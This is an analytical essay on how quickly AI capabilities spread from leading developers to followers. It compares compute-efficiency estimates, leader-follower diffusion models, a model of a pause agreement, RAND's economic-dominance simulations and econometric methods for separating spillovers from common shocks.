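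The individual lines vary widely. The compute used to reach a score of 20 fell about 9-fold a year, but for a score of 45 it fell about 30,000-fold. In the author's data, the first model to reach 45 was xAI's Grok 3, because the author had no good compute estimate for OpenAI's earlier o1 and left it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 45 about a week later with much less compute. The drop was so steep because xAI had used a great deal of compute, not because anyone had made a huge discovery that week. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the whole result, so the author removed both. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated the speed of catching up, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests.

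As a check on the estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of performance falls 60-fold a year, MIRI compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and performed better with about a tenth of the training compute. This fits the estimate, under which a tenfold reduction should take about seven months. But Alibaba trained the newer model partly on outputs from larger Qwen3 models, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to build those. A developer without access to such models might not have achieved the same reduction.

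Other estimates are lower:

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed result | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' 2024 study | About 3-fold | Initial training only, 2012–2023 |
| Dario Amodei's guess in 2025 | About 4-fold | Personal judgement |
| Direct comparison by Ho and colleagues in 2025 | Median about 10-fold, range 2 to 400 | Models on a scale like the ECI |
| MIRI's overall judgement | 20-fold, 80% interval 2 to 200 | Expected for 2026 |

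*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the two lowest figures with a third estimate of 3-fold a year. The third estimate comes from the prices of running models rather than the compute used to train them, so its agreement with the other two is less reassuring than it looks. Epoch AI thinks the fall is several-fold a year and perhaps tenfold or more, but warns that changing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate almost tenfold.

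DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 after using an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's author also predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10²³, a twentieth as many. The critic predicted about 3 × 10²³. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, and the far stronger Claude Fable 5 scored only 60 on the new version in June 2026, so checking these forecasts will require running the old tests on new models.

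### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catching up means reaching a known level with less compute, while moving the frontier means reaching a new level, usually with as much compute as the leader can get. A developer that is catching up can copy outputs, read papers and skip experiments that others have already tried. Catch-up estimates also track the model that used the least compute to reach each level, but the frontier depends on a few very large projects whose developers may care little about saving compute.

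The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows a rough comparison of the two rates. If a tenfold gain in effective compute adds 15 points, methods that improved 16-fold a year would raise the frontier by 18 points a year without any more chips, and methods that improved 60-fold would raise it by 27. The frontier has actually risen by about 14 points a year, which requires an 8.6-fold annual gain from better methods and extra compute combined. On that assumption, the leaders' methods can't be improving as fast as followers are catching up. But this conclusion depends heavily on how many points a tenfold gain adds. If it adds only 10 at the frontier, a rise of 14 points a year requires a 25-fold gain, and the leaders' methods could be improving 16-fold a year.

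Catch-up rates matter most because they determine how long an advantage in compute protects a leader. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute used for the leader's latest model, and that amount doesn't grow. If the compute needed to get the same result falls 3-fold a year, the follower needs about 25 months to match the model, and if it falls 16-fold a year, 10 months. By then the leader will have advanced further, so a fast catch-up rate doesn't mean the gap is closing.

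### The reflection problem

Fast catch-up does not prove that developers learn from each other, because followers' costs would also fall if every company made the same improvements separately, or if all of them could buy better training data from the same suppliers.

Social scientists face this difficulty whenever members of a group behave alike. The economist Charles Manski calls it the *reflection problem*. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time. An observer who knows nothing about optics can't tell, however long they watch, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

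A simple model of AI companies has the same problem. Suppose that each company's yearly progress consists of a direct gain *c* from cheaper chips, plus a fraction *b* of the average company's progress, which it learns from the others. If *ȳ* is the average progress, then

ȳ = c + bȳ, so ȳ = c / (1 − b)

An average gain of 10 points a year fits three cases equally well: *c* = 10 and *b* = 0, where no company learns from another; *c* = 5 and *b* = 0.5; and *c* = 2 and *b* = 0.8. If secrecy ended all learning between companies, progress would stay at 10 points a year in the first case but drop to 5 in the second and 2 in the third.

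Manski (1993), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, found that researchers can't solve this problem without knowing in advance who belongs to which group. Even then, they will struggle if whatever defines a group also affects results directly. Chinese AI companies, for example, may learn mostly from each other, but they also face the same restrictions on buying chips.

Release dates are only weak evidence that a method passed from one developer to another. If Nvidia delivers its new chips to one company in March and to another in September, the second may repeat the first's progress six months later without having learned anything from the first.

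Knowing in more detail who learns from whom could help more. Blume, Brock, Durlauf and Jayaraman (2013) study what researchers can infer from different amounts of information about a network. Suppose company A can learn from B, and B from C, but A has no contact with C. If a fire destroys C's laboratory and A later slows down, the effect probably reached A through B. AI companies are rarely so clearly cut off from each other, because they read the same papers and can try each other's products.

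### How economists separate learning from rivalry

Research by one company can help another that learns from it, or harm another by taking away its customers. In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these two effects in ordinary industries by measuring how close companies were in technology and, separately, how close they were in the products they sold. *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) explains the design and applies it to newer data.

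Each company *i* has a list *Tᵢ* of the shares of its patents that fall into each of 426 technology classes. The technological closeness of companies *i* and *j* is

TECHᵢⱼ = (Tᵢ · Tⱼ) / (|Tᵢ| |Tⱼ|)

which is 1 if their patents have the same mix and 0 if they share no classes. A company with half its patents in chips and half in software has a closeness of 0.71 to a company that patents only software. The economists then multiplied every other company's accumulated research spending by its closeness to company *i* and added up the results, which gives the pool of research that *i* might learn from. They built a matching pool of rivals' research from each company's sales in different industries.

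The original study covered 705 American companies between 1981 and 2001. When other companies' research in similar technologies was 10% larger, a company's market value was about 3.7% higher relative to its capital, and its sales were about 1.8% higher for the same labour, equipment and research. When product rivals' research was 10% larger, a company's market value was about 0.8% lower. The benefits from others' research therefore outweighed the harm from competition. In the larger update, Lucking and colleagues estimated that an extra dollar of research earned a 14% return for the company that spent it and a 58% return for society.

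A common cause could still produce these patterns. For example, rising demand for software might raise every software company's research spending and market value together. The economists therefore used changes in research tax credits, which differ between American states. If a state makes research cheaper for one company, and technologically similar companies elsewhere then become more productive, rising demand for their products is unlikely to be the reason.

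With this correction, the update found that the link between other companies' research and market value fell by two thirds, so a common cause may explain much of the original link. The link with productivity became slightly stronger. An estimate based only on market values, without the tax data, would have greatly overstated how much companies gain from each other's research.

Nobody can yet repeat this study for frontier AI. The update used three decades of accounts from 1,985 companies, while only about ten companies compete near the AI frontier, and most don't publish what they spend on research. Patents are a poor guide to methods that developers keep secret. The study's design also requires some companies that use similar technology but sell different products, and others that sell similar products but use different technology. The leading AI companies train similar models and sell them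 to similar customers, so it would be almost impossible to separate their closeness in technology from their closeness in the market.

Sudden changes in access to models might take the place of tax credits. MIRI mentions reports that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, but OpenAI had strong models of its own, so the effect may have been too small to detect. A cut-off that stopped MiniMax's copying would be more informative. If MiniMax's next models then improved more slowly than those of similar companies that had never relied on Claude, that would be good evidence that copying had been driving its progress. An analyst would need the date of the cut-off, the training dates of MiniMax's models, and some assurance that the company hadn't switched to copying someone else.

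## Models of a leader and a follower

Cutting a company off from the leader's AI models would help reveal how much it learns from the leader. Until something changes, a follower that learns a great deal from the leader can look exactly like one that learns very little. A model with only two actors, either companies or countries, shows why.

Suppose the leader's capability rises by v points a month. The follower gains a points a month from its own research and also learns from the leader. This diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap G each month. The gap therefore changes each month by

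G′ = v − a − δG

When the gap is small, the follower learns little and falls further behind. When the gap is large, the follower learns enough to catch up a little. The gap stops changing at

G* = (v − a) / δ

Suppose the leader gains 1.25 points a month and the follower's own research adds 0.5. If diffusion also closes a tenth of the gap each month, the gap settles at 0.75/0.1 = 7.5 points, where diffusion adds the 0.75 points a month that the follower needs to match the leader's pace. The leader gains 7.5 points in six months, so the follower stays six months behind.

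### Followers with the same lag

Another follower might add 1.0 point a month through its own research but close only one thirtieth of the gap each month through diffusion. Its gap would settle at 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, which is again a six-month lag, so its monthly scores would match the other follower's. A company that learned nothing from the leader could also stay 7.5 points behind if it started there and its own research added 1.25 points a month.

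The followers behave differently if the leader stops. The gap then closes at a speed of a + δG, and diffusion fades as there is less left to learn. Solving the equation gives a catch-up time of

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

This is about 9.2 months (10 × ln 2.5) for the first follower and about 6.7 months (30 × ln 1.25) for the second.

| | Mostly diffusion | Mostly own research | Own research only |
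|---|---|---|---|
| Own speed (points a month) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| Fraction of the gap closed each month | 1/10 | 1/30 | 0 |
| Share of progress from diffusion | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Steady lag | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Catch-up time if the leader stops | 9.2 months | 6.7 months | 6 months |
| If the leader slows to 0.75 points a month | Gap settles at 2.5 points | Overtakes after 21 months | Overtakes after 15 months |

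A steady lag alone therefore can't show how much diffusion there is, which a government would need to know if it wanted its companies to slow down. In the last row, the follower that relies mostly on diffusion never overtakes the leader, because its own research is slower than the leader's even after the leader slows down. The other two followers do overtake the leader.

An analyst might be able to estimate δ from how quickly the gap shrinks after the leader makes a sudden jump. If the leader releases a model 4 points above its usual trend, half of the extra gap disappears in about 7 months when δ is one tenth and in about 21 months when δ is one thirtieth. But ECI scores are uncertain by several points, and the leader will usually jump again long before 21 months are up.

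### When the gap grows without limit

So far the gap always settles, because neither actor's AI helps with its research. To add feedback, suppose that each point of capability adds r points a month to a developer's own speed. The leader is G points ahead, so feedback gives it an extra rG points a month over the follower. The equation becomes

G′ = (v − a) + (r − δ)G

where v and a are now the parts of each developer's speed that don't depend on its AI. Feedback widens the gap in proportion to its size, and diffusion narrows it in proportion to its size. If r is smaller than δ, the gap still settles, at (v − a)/(δ − r). If they are equal, the gap grows by v − a every month. If r is larger, the gap grows faster and faster without limit.

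Suppose that two followers have indistinguishable scores until feedback starts, when both are 7.5 points behind the leader. Suppose also that r is 0.05 for everyone, with capability measured from the followers' starting level. The gap between the leader and the follower that relies mostly on diffusion rises and settles at 15 points. The gap to the follower that relies mostly on its own research reaches 19 points after two years and 46 after five, and never stops growing.

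A follower's lag can shrink even while its gap to the leader grows without limit. After two years in this example, the second follower's gap has more than doubled, to 19 points. But the leader is now moving at 5.4 points a month, so the follower's lag has fallen from six months to less than four.

The lag can lengthen if only the leader's AI speeds up research. With the same value of r, it would rise towards 8 months for the first follower and 18 for the second. The lag can't settle above 1/δ months (10 for the first follower and 30 for the second) as long as diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the gap and the leader never slows down.

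This ceiling comes from assuming that a follower who is ten times as far behind learns ten times as much each month. That seems reasonable for small gaps, but less so for large ones. A company that is far behind may not have enough engineers to absorb everything the leader reveals, or enough chips to use it. If there is a limit to how much the follower can learn in a month, a leader that is the only one to benefit from feedback will keep pulling further ahead, in months as well as in points. Modeling diffusion as a fixed fraction of the gap therefore rules out this kind of runaway leader, whatever the data.

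### Gan's model of a pause

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a model of this type to ask how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause AI development. Capability runs from 0, for an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, for an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed takes 18 months to get from one to the other. The follower's progress is

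F_B′ = a_B e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ max(F − F_B, 0)

- F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's.
- a_B is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, measured at a capability of 0. The factor e^(γt) makes research capacity double every year. Compute doubles every six months, but four times the compute only doubles the speed of research.
- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the feedback. It makes research ten times as productive at a capability of 1 as at 0.
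- The last term is diffusion, which stops if the follower overtakes.

Gan sets a_B and δ so that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped, rather than estimating them from data on AI models. These two targets come from the AI Futures Project, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly a year. Fitting the model to them gives a δ of 10.6% a month and implies that diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

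The 81% is therefore a consequence of two assumptions and not a measurement, as Gan points out. In the simple model without feedback, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is

T / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

where u is the follower's gain from diffusion divided by its gain from its own research. A ratio of 2 gives a diffusion share of 80%, almost the same as in the full model. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a lag of four months would give 94% and a lag of eight months 58%. If we keep the six-month lag but assume a catch-up time of seven months, the share falls to 27%. Analysts can at least estimate lags from released models, but nobody has seen how long a follower takes to catch a leading country that has stopped, because none has.

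Gan also varies the share while keeping the lag at six months, and the results below show how much the share matters. In a pause, both countries stop improving their AI, but their stock of chips keeps growing. The later a follower secretly restarted, the more compute it would have and the sooner it would catch up. Under Gan's assumed values for each country's gains from cooperation and for the cost of monitoring, the agreement is worth keeping only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months.

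| Diffusion's share of initial progress | Follower's own research, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after a two-year pause | Agreement can last until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 3.6 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 2.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | It can't start |

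The dates also depend on the assumed gains and costs. Halving the cost of monitoring changes 18.9 months to 31.8. Even with those assumptions fixed, an agreement between the same two countries, with the same lag, could last a year and a half or not begin at all, depending on the diffusion share, which has not been measured.

The second column suggests a way to test the 81%. It implies that the follower researches at only 13% of the leader's pace when the two have the same capability on the same date. According to Gan, the leader would research at that pace with 1.7% of its compute. A country that had a tenth of the leader's compute and used it equally well would research at about 32% of the leader's pace (the square root of a tenth). That would put it between the second and third rows, with a catch-up time of roughly eight or nine months rather than 12. Good estimates of both countries' research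 compute could therefore replace the assumed catch-up time, although whether the follower uses its compute as well as the leader does would also need checking.

The low pace also explains one of the paper's odder results. If the follower advances in secret while the leader observes a full 36-month pause, the follower overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first, at month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nobody to learn from and must rely on its own slow research. A follower that had relied less on diffusion would be much harder for the leader to catch.

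The share also affects which policies a government would choose to preserve its lead. In the simple model, cutting either of the first two followers' own research speed by 10% adds about 19 days to its catch-up time. Cutting diffusion by 10% adds about 10 days for the follower that relies mostly on diffusion but only 2 days for the other. In Gan's full model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. The full model's results make better security against leaks look attractive, but that model already assumes that leaks and imitation matter a great deal.

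Since δ is 10.6%, the follower can never lag by more than a little over nine months, even if the leader races at full speed. The capability index also has a maximum of 1, so the gap can't grow without limit. The model suits questions about pauses, but it isn't evidence that a runaway lead is unlikely, because its assumptions rule one out.

### RAND's model of two economies

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, is about runaway leads. The actors are again countries or blocs of countries. A leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when its early lead reinforces itself and the follower can't restore the balance in any useful length of time. The leader need not have conquered or coerced anyone.

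The model follows several gaps at once: x in the quality of AI technology, z in how widely AI is deployed in the economy, h in hardware, k in other capital, and y in income per person. All are differences in logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. After the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year by

x′ = λ_x x + β z

z′ = ρ x + λ_z z − τ max(z − h, 0)

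h′ = μ y + λ_h h

The three λ terms describe how each gap changes by itself. For example, a λ_x of −0.14 halves the technology gap in about five years as knowledge spreads. λ_x combines feedback and diffusion, so it corresponds to r − δ in the simple model. β measures how much a country improves its AI by using it widely, and ρ measures how much better AI leads to wider use. μ measures how much of a higher income goes into hardware. The term with τ holds back a leader that wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run. Only the AI that runs produces learning, so h then replaces z in the first equation.

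Income depends 30% on the capital gap and 70% on technology and deployment. Sytsma considers both an economy where investment responds at once to higher productivity and one where capital builds up slowly. Together with the hardware limit, this gives four cases.

| | Enough hardware | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Gaps grow if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | Gaps grow if extra income buys hardware fast enough to lift the limit |
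| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition, but the income gap opens later | Technology, hardware and capital can all reinforce each other, with delays |

The simplest route to dominance is a positive λ_x, which means that better AI speeds up AI research by more than diffusion helps the follower. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion, but the condition is much weaker than the name suggests, since at a λ_x of 0.02 the gap would take 35 years to double.

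### Dominance without an intelligence explosion

Gaps can also grow when λ_x is negative and technology, left to itself, leaks to the follower. With enough hardware, this happens if

βρ > λ_x λ_z

Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each shrink by 20% a year on their own, so λ_x and λ_z are both −0.2. If β and ρ are 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.04. Better technology leads to wider use, and wider use improves the technology faster than the follower can copy it. Both gaps then grow by about 10% a year. A leader that starts with AI twice as good and twice as widely used would be about four times ahead on both after seven years and 16 times ahead after 14. If β and ρ were 0.1, the left side would be only 0.01 and the lead would fade.

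When hardware limits deployment, a second loop can take over. The leader earns more, spends the income on chips and data centres, runs more AI, learns from running it, and earns more again. If capital adjusts quickly, the condition is

βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ)

Sytsma considers values of μ from 0.003 to 0.1, which correspond to spending between 0.3% and 10% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure. The top of the range is meant to resemble a wartime effort. If β is 0.5 and the technology and hardware gaps each fade by 20% a year, the lead starts to reinforce itself when μ passes 0.057, or 5.7% of GDP. A chip shortage can therefore protect a leader that is rich enough to overcome it by spending before the follower does.

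Neither loop requires AI that does AI research or even outperforms people. In one of the report's illustrations, AI agents are only as productive as human workers and all the leader's advantages would fade quickly on their own, but strong learning from deployment still produces an income gap comparable to the one from an intelligence explosion. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task. An appendix shows that dropping this assumption changes how deployment affects income but does not rule out dominance.

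These loops fit Hanson's UberTool better than Yudkowsky's self-improving AI, because the advantage comes from a business that finances and improves itself. Hanson thought selling products and buying inputs would keep competitors close behind. In Sytsma's model, sales can widen the gap if the seller learns more from its customers than its rivals learn from it.

### How often dominance arose

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, which gives eight combinations with 500 runs each. Sytsma drew the other values at random from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

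| Head start | Capital | Lead fades | Lead grows, but income gap stays below 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quick | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slow | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quick | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slow | 20% | 21% | 58% |

Across all eight combinations, the lead faded in about 21% of runs and reached a 100-fold income gap in about 51%. In the remaining 28%, the lead was growing but still modest, with the leader on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so calling these runs "dominance" reflects the lead's growth more than its size. The length of the head start had little effect on whether the lead grew but a large effect on how extreme the result was.

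These percentages depend heavily on the range for λ_x, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so they should not be read as chances that a country will dominate. Any positive value makes the lead grow, and five eighths of the range is positive, so Sytsma would expect about 62% of runs to diverge from this range alone. If the upper limit were 0.10, a quarter of the draws would be positive and the lead would fade in about 42% of runs, twice as many as before.

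The upper limit of 0.50 is weakly supported. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software improves at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year and supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, an increase of 3 × 1.4. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of technology and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader after diffusion. This gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4, or about 0.5. The debate is about how much of the extra speed stays with the leader, and if that were a twentieth instead of a quarter, the result would be about 0.1.

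Other routes to extreme dominance were rare in the simulations. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ_x. Hardware reinvestment produced 80, and the loop between technology and deployment produced only 2, mostly because growing deployment soon reached the hardware limit. About 1,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a negative λ_x, so roughly one in 18 of those ended in a 100-fold gap, compared with more than three quarters of the rest. Dominance without an intelligence explosion is possible under the equations, but within these ranges it is usually slow or mild.

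The distinction matters because a follower has more chance of stopping the slower kind. Sytsma reran the extreme cases with the follower intervening once the leader was five times as rich. A medium-strength intervention that restricted the leader's computing hardware and slowed its research prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases without an intelligence explosion but only 6% of cases with one. The 68% figure is based on only about 80 runs.

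The gap grows without limit partly because the model's equations are linear. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap would instead approach a very large but finite size.

### Catching up without learning from the leader

Weaker developers can improve without learning anything directly from the leader. Fogelson and colleagues describe "meek" developers, which have fixed budgets but improve through cheaper hardware and shared methods.

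The paper's illustration uses rough historical rates. Each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.36-fold and shared methods improve efficiency 2.8-fold, so a developer with a fixed budget increases its effective compute 3.8-fold. The frontier developer also triples its spending each year, so its effective compute grows 11.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the fixed-budget developer's effective compute grows 55% as fast as the frontier developer's. In the simple model, a is therefore 55% of v and δ is zero, so the follower makes progress of its own that doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

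With δ at zero, the gap in capability grows forever, and the lag grows by a little over five months every year. Weaker models therefore catch up only on measures that have a maximum. The paper illustrates this with METR's time horizon and with success rates on tasks of a fixed length. If both developers start at GPT-4's level in March 2023, the paper's formulas give these results.

| Time since GPT-4 | Frontier: success on one-hour tasks | Fixed budget: success on one-hour tasks | Frontier: time horizon | Fixed budget: time horizon |
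|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years | 83% | 49% | 6 hours | 58 minutes |
| 10 years | More than 99.9% | 97% | 14,000 hours | 67 hours |

The gap in success rates is near its widest after three and a half years, at 34 percentage points, and almost disappears by the tenth year. Over the same period, the frontier's advantage in task length grows from about sixfold to more than 200-fold. Fogelson and colleagues describe these numbers as stylised estimates, not forecasts. The calculations use METR's original doubling time of seven months, which is longer than recent estimates, so the contrast between the columns is more useful than the dates.

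A measure with a maximum is sometimes the right one, as in chess. Chess engines keep improving, but a cheap smartphone can already beat any human world champion, so someone who only wants to beat people doesn't need a stronger one. The same applies to a dangerous skill that does most of its harm once an AI is good enough at it, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If the frontier reached such a skill three years after GPT-4, a developer with a fixed budget would reach it about two and a half years later at the paper's rates. A growing lead at the frontier would therefore do little to reassure a government worried about that skill.

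In other cases, small differences still matter. If a government gives a whole contract to the best AI model, the frontier developer can win every time, even with a tiny advantage. In cybersecurity, whether an attack succeeds may depend on how the attacker's AI compares with the defender's, rather than on a fixed standard.

The argument is fairly robust to secrecy. Fogelson and colleagues accept that leading developers may keep some methods to themselves, which would slow everyone else down. Followers would still eventually catch up on measures with a maximum, provided that shared progress did not stop entirely. But this could take a long time, and the gap on such measures usually widens before it narrows. A policy that had to work within five years could face a concentrated industry for the whole period, even if the theorem held in the long run.

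### Exchanging the assumptions

The three papers reach different conclusions partly because each leaves out something that another includes. Putting one paper's assumption into another's model shows how much that assumption affects the conclusion.

The meek developer in the last example falls further behind every year because nothing diffuses to it from the leader. If diffusion also closed a tenth of the capability gap each month, the developer's lag would settle at 0.45/0.1, or about four and a half months. Epoch AI found a similar lag in early 2026, when open models trailed the frontier by four months. The match is weak evidence for that rate of diffusion, because extra spending by developers of open models could produce the same lag.

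Gan and Sytsma both include diffusion but assume very different speeds. Gan's rate of 10.6% a month would by itself halve a gap in six and a half months, while the fastest decay in Sytsma's range would take more than two years. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Sytsma's is net of feedback and describes technology across a whole economy, which takes longer to spread than a method for training AI models. Still, if we put Gan's speed into the RAND model, λ_x becomes about −1.3 and every intelligence explosion disappears. Reinvestment could still produce dominance when hardware limits deployment. But even with the strongest learning from deployment and the slowest-fading hardware lead that Sytsma considers, the leader would have to spend nearly 6% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure.

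The other two papers can both be right. Suppose a leading country becomes 100 times as rich as its rival through an intelligence explosion, while shared methods and cheaper chips keep improving the rival's AI. Fogelson and colleagues' theorem would still apply, because it allows the frontier to grow at any exponential rate. Both countries' AI would score close to full marks on any fixed test, and the rival could acquire every dangerous skill that the leader had ten years earlier. Someone who tracked only test scores would miss the gap in wealth and report that the rival had caught up.

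## Building and testing a model with many developers

A realistic model needs at least eight companies, because that many were within 10 points of each other on the ECI in June 2026. A model with one leader and one follower can't include a third company that learns from both and overtakes them. No published model appears to give each company its own capability, computing budget, learning and release decisions. The model below combines parts from several sources, and nobody has fitted it to data.

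Each month, the true capability C of company i rises by

C_i(t+1) − C_i(t) = R_i(t) + b_i τ(t) + δ_i L_i(t) + u_i(t)

- R_i is the company's own research, given by R_i = a_i (x_i K_i)^ε e^(ρC_i). K_i is its compute, x_i is the share it spends on making AI more capable, and a_i is its efficiency. The last factor is feedback. This is Gan's equation for the leading country, applied to a company. In Gan's version, a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research, and ε is one half.
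- τ is the common trend, a gain that reaches every company that month, and b_i is how much company i benefits from it. The regressions with a constant for each period estimate something like τ but treat every b_i as equal. Cheaper chips don't belong here if they already appear in K_i.
- L_i is what the company could learn from others, given by L_i = Σ_j w_ij max(C_j − C_i, 0). The weight w_ij is how much i learns from j, and the weights add up to 1. Gan's diffusion term has one rival, and the weights extend it to a network of the kind that Blume, Brock and colleagues study.
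- u_i is everything else, such as a lucky training run.

Outsiders don't see C_i. They see a score y_i on the day a model comes out:

y_i(t) = C_i(t − ℓ_i) + v_i(t)

where ℓ_i is the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, and v_i is the error in the score. A simple release rule is that a company publishes a model once it beats the company's last release by k_i points. A company with a k_i of 2 will look busier than one with a k_i of 8, even if they progress at the same speed.

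Feedback depends on C_i, because a company's staff can use its unreleased models. Whether learning also depends on C_i is less clear. A rival can learn from C_i by hiring the company's engineers, but if it can only study published models, it learns from an older and weaker system.

Suppose company B's own research adds 0.6 points in a month and the common trend adds 0.3. B is also 5 points behind A, the only company it learns from, and closes 6% of that gap a month, which adds another 0.3. B therefore gains 1.2 points that month. If B releases each model two months after building it, outsiders see a score of 150 on release day when B already has about 152.4 internally.

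Ten companies have 90 possible w_ij weights, and Epoch AI's July 2026 table has only 168 models, so the analyst would have to restrict the weights, perhaps by setting them from records of hiring and access to rivals' models. The formula also assumes that a company never learns from a weaker one, which is wrong if DeepSeek's published methods helped companies ahead of it.

### Company shocks and common shocks

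Economists face a similar problem with GDP, because they want to know whether a good year came from the whole economy or from a few firms. They usually assumed that the luck of individual firms averages out. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that this fails when some firms are very large. If each firm's growth varies independently by σ, the total varies by

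σ_total = σ × h

where h is the square root of the sum of the firms' squared shares. With a million equal firms and a σ of 12%, the total varies by 0.012%, which is negligible. The actual h for American firms in 2008 was 5.3%, so the total varies by about 0.63%. Gabaix argues that ordinary amplification can turn this into business cycles of realistic size.

AI is much more concentrated than that. On the December 2025 compute figures, the five American developers' Herfindahl–Hirschman index was about 2,220, or 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its square root, h, was 0.47. If those five were the whole field and each one's growth varied independently by 12%, the total would vary by nearly 6%, so an analyst can't assume that a jump in the total came from a common cause.

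To measure the contribution of individual firms, Gabaix uses a "granular residual":

Γ(t) = Σ_i s_i(t−1) × [g_i(t) − ḡ(t)]

Here s_i is a firm's sales divided by GDP, g_i is its growth in sales per worker, and ḡ is the average growth across firms. Suppose one firm produces half of an economy's output and a million tiny firms produce the rest. GDP grows by 3%, the big firm by 6% and the tiny firms by about 0% on average. A general boom would have made the tiny firms grow too, so the 3% almost certainly came from the big firm. In this case Γ is 0.5 × 6% = 3%.

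Gabaix applied this to the 100 largest American firms outside oil, energy and finance, using data from 1951 to 2008. The residual explained roughly a third of the variation in GDP growth. When he compared each firm with others in its industry, the figure was nearly half in one specification. He calls the results provisional because he had no independent source of shocks to individual firms.

The method works only if firms respond to common shocks in the same way, or in a way that their size or industry predicts. If the top firm is unusually sensitive to a common shock, Γ includes its extra response as if it were specific to that firm. This is a serious risk in AI, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some published methods help developers with large budgets most. When such a method appears, the leader gains more than other developers, and Γ would wrongly count the difference as the leader's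 own progress.

It also needs a good estimate of the average. With two companies of equal size, Γ is always zero, because one is as far above their average as the other is below it. An analyst could instead estimate the average from hundreds of small developers, but this works only if a small developer benefits from the common trend about as much as OpenAI does.

### Decomposing an average and a maximum

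A field's average can also rise because weak companies leave or strong ones arrive. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, separate these effects for the productivity of an industry. The average weights each firm by its market share, and its change is

ΔΦ = (Φ_S2 − Φ_S1) + s_E2 (Φ_E2 − Φ_S2) + s_X1 (Φ_S1 − Φ_X1)

Φ is the average for a group of firms and s is the group's share. S stands for firms that survive from period 1 to period 2, E for firms that enter and X for firms that exit. Entrants raise the overall average only if their own average in period 2 is higher than the survivors'.

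Suppose three AI companies have these ECI scores, with shares of compute as weights. During the year, C closes and D starts up.

| Company | Share of compute | Score in year 1 | Score in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 150 | 158 |
| B | 40% | 145 | 164 |
| C | 20% (year 1) | 140 | Closed |
| D | 20% (year 2) | Not yet founded | 156 |

The weighted average (146 to 160) and the frontier (150 to 164) both rise by 14 points, but for different reasons.

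| Source of the change | Average | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving companies A and B | +13.5 | +14 |
| Exit of C | +1.5 | 0 |
| Entry of D | −1.0 | 0 |

An older method that Melitz and Polanec criticise compares entrants with the previous period's average. Under that method, D's contribution would be +2 points rather than −1, because its score of 156 is well above the previous year's average of 146. In a field that improves as quickly as AI, this makes almost any new company look like a source of progress. The bias was large even in Slovenian manufacturing, where problems in measuring entry and exit accounted for up to 10 percentage points of the 40% to 50% growth in productivity between 1995 and 2000.

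The decomposition doesn't apply to the frontier, because it weights each company by its share, as an average does, while the frontier is a maximum and depends only on the top-scoring company. The other companies have no effect on it until one of them overtakes the leader. D's arrival changes the average but not the frontier, although D would have raised the frontier by 6 points if it had scored 170.

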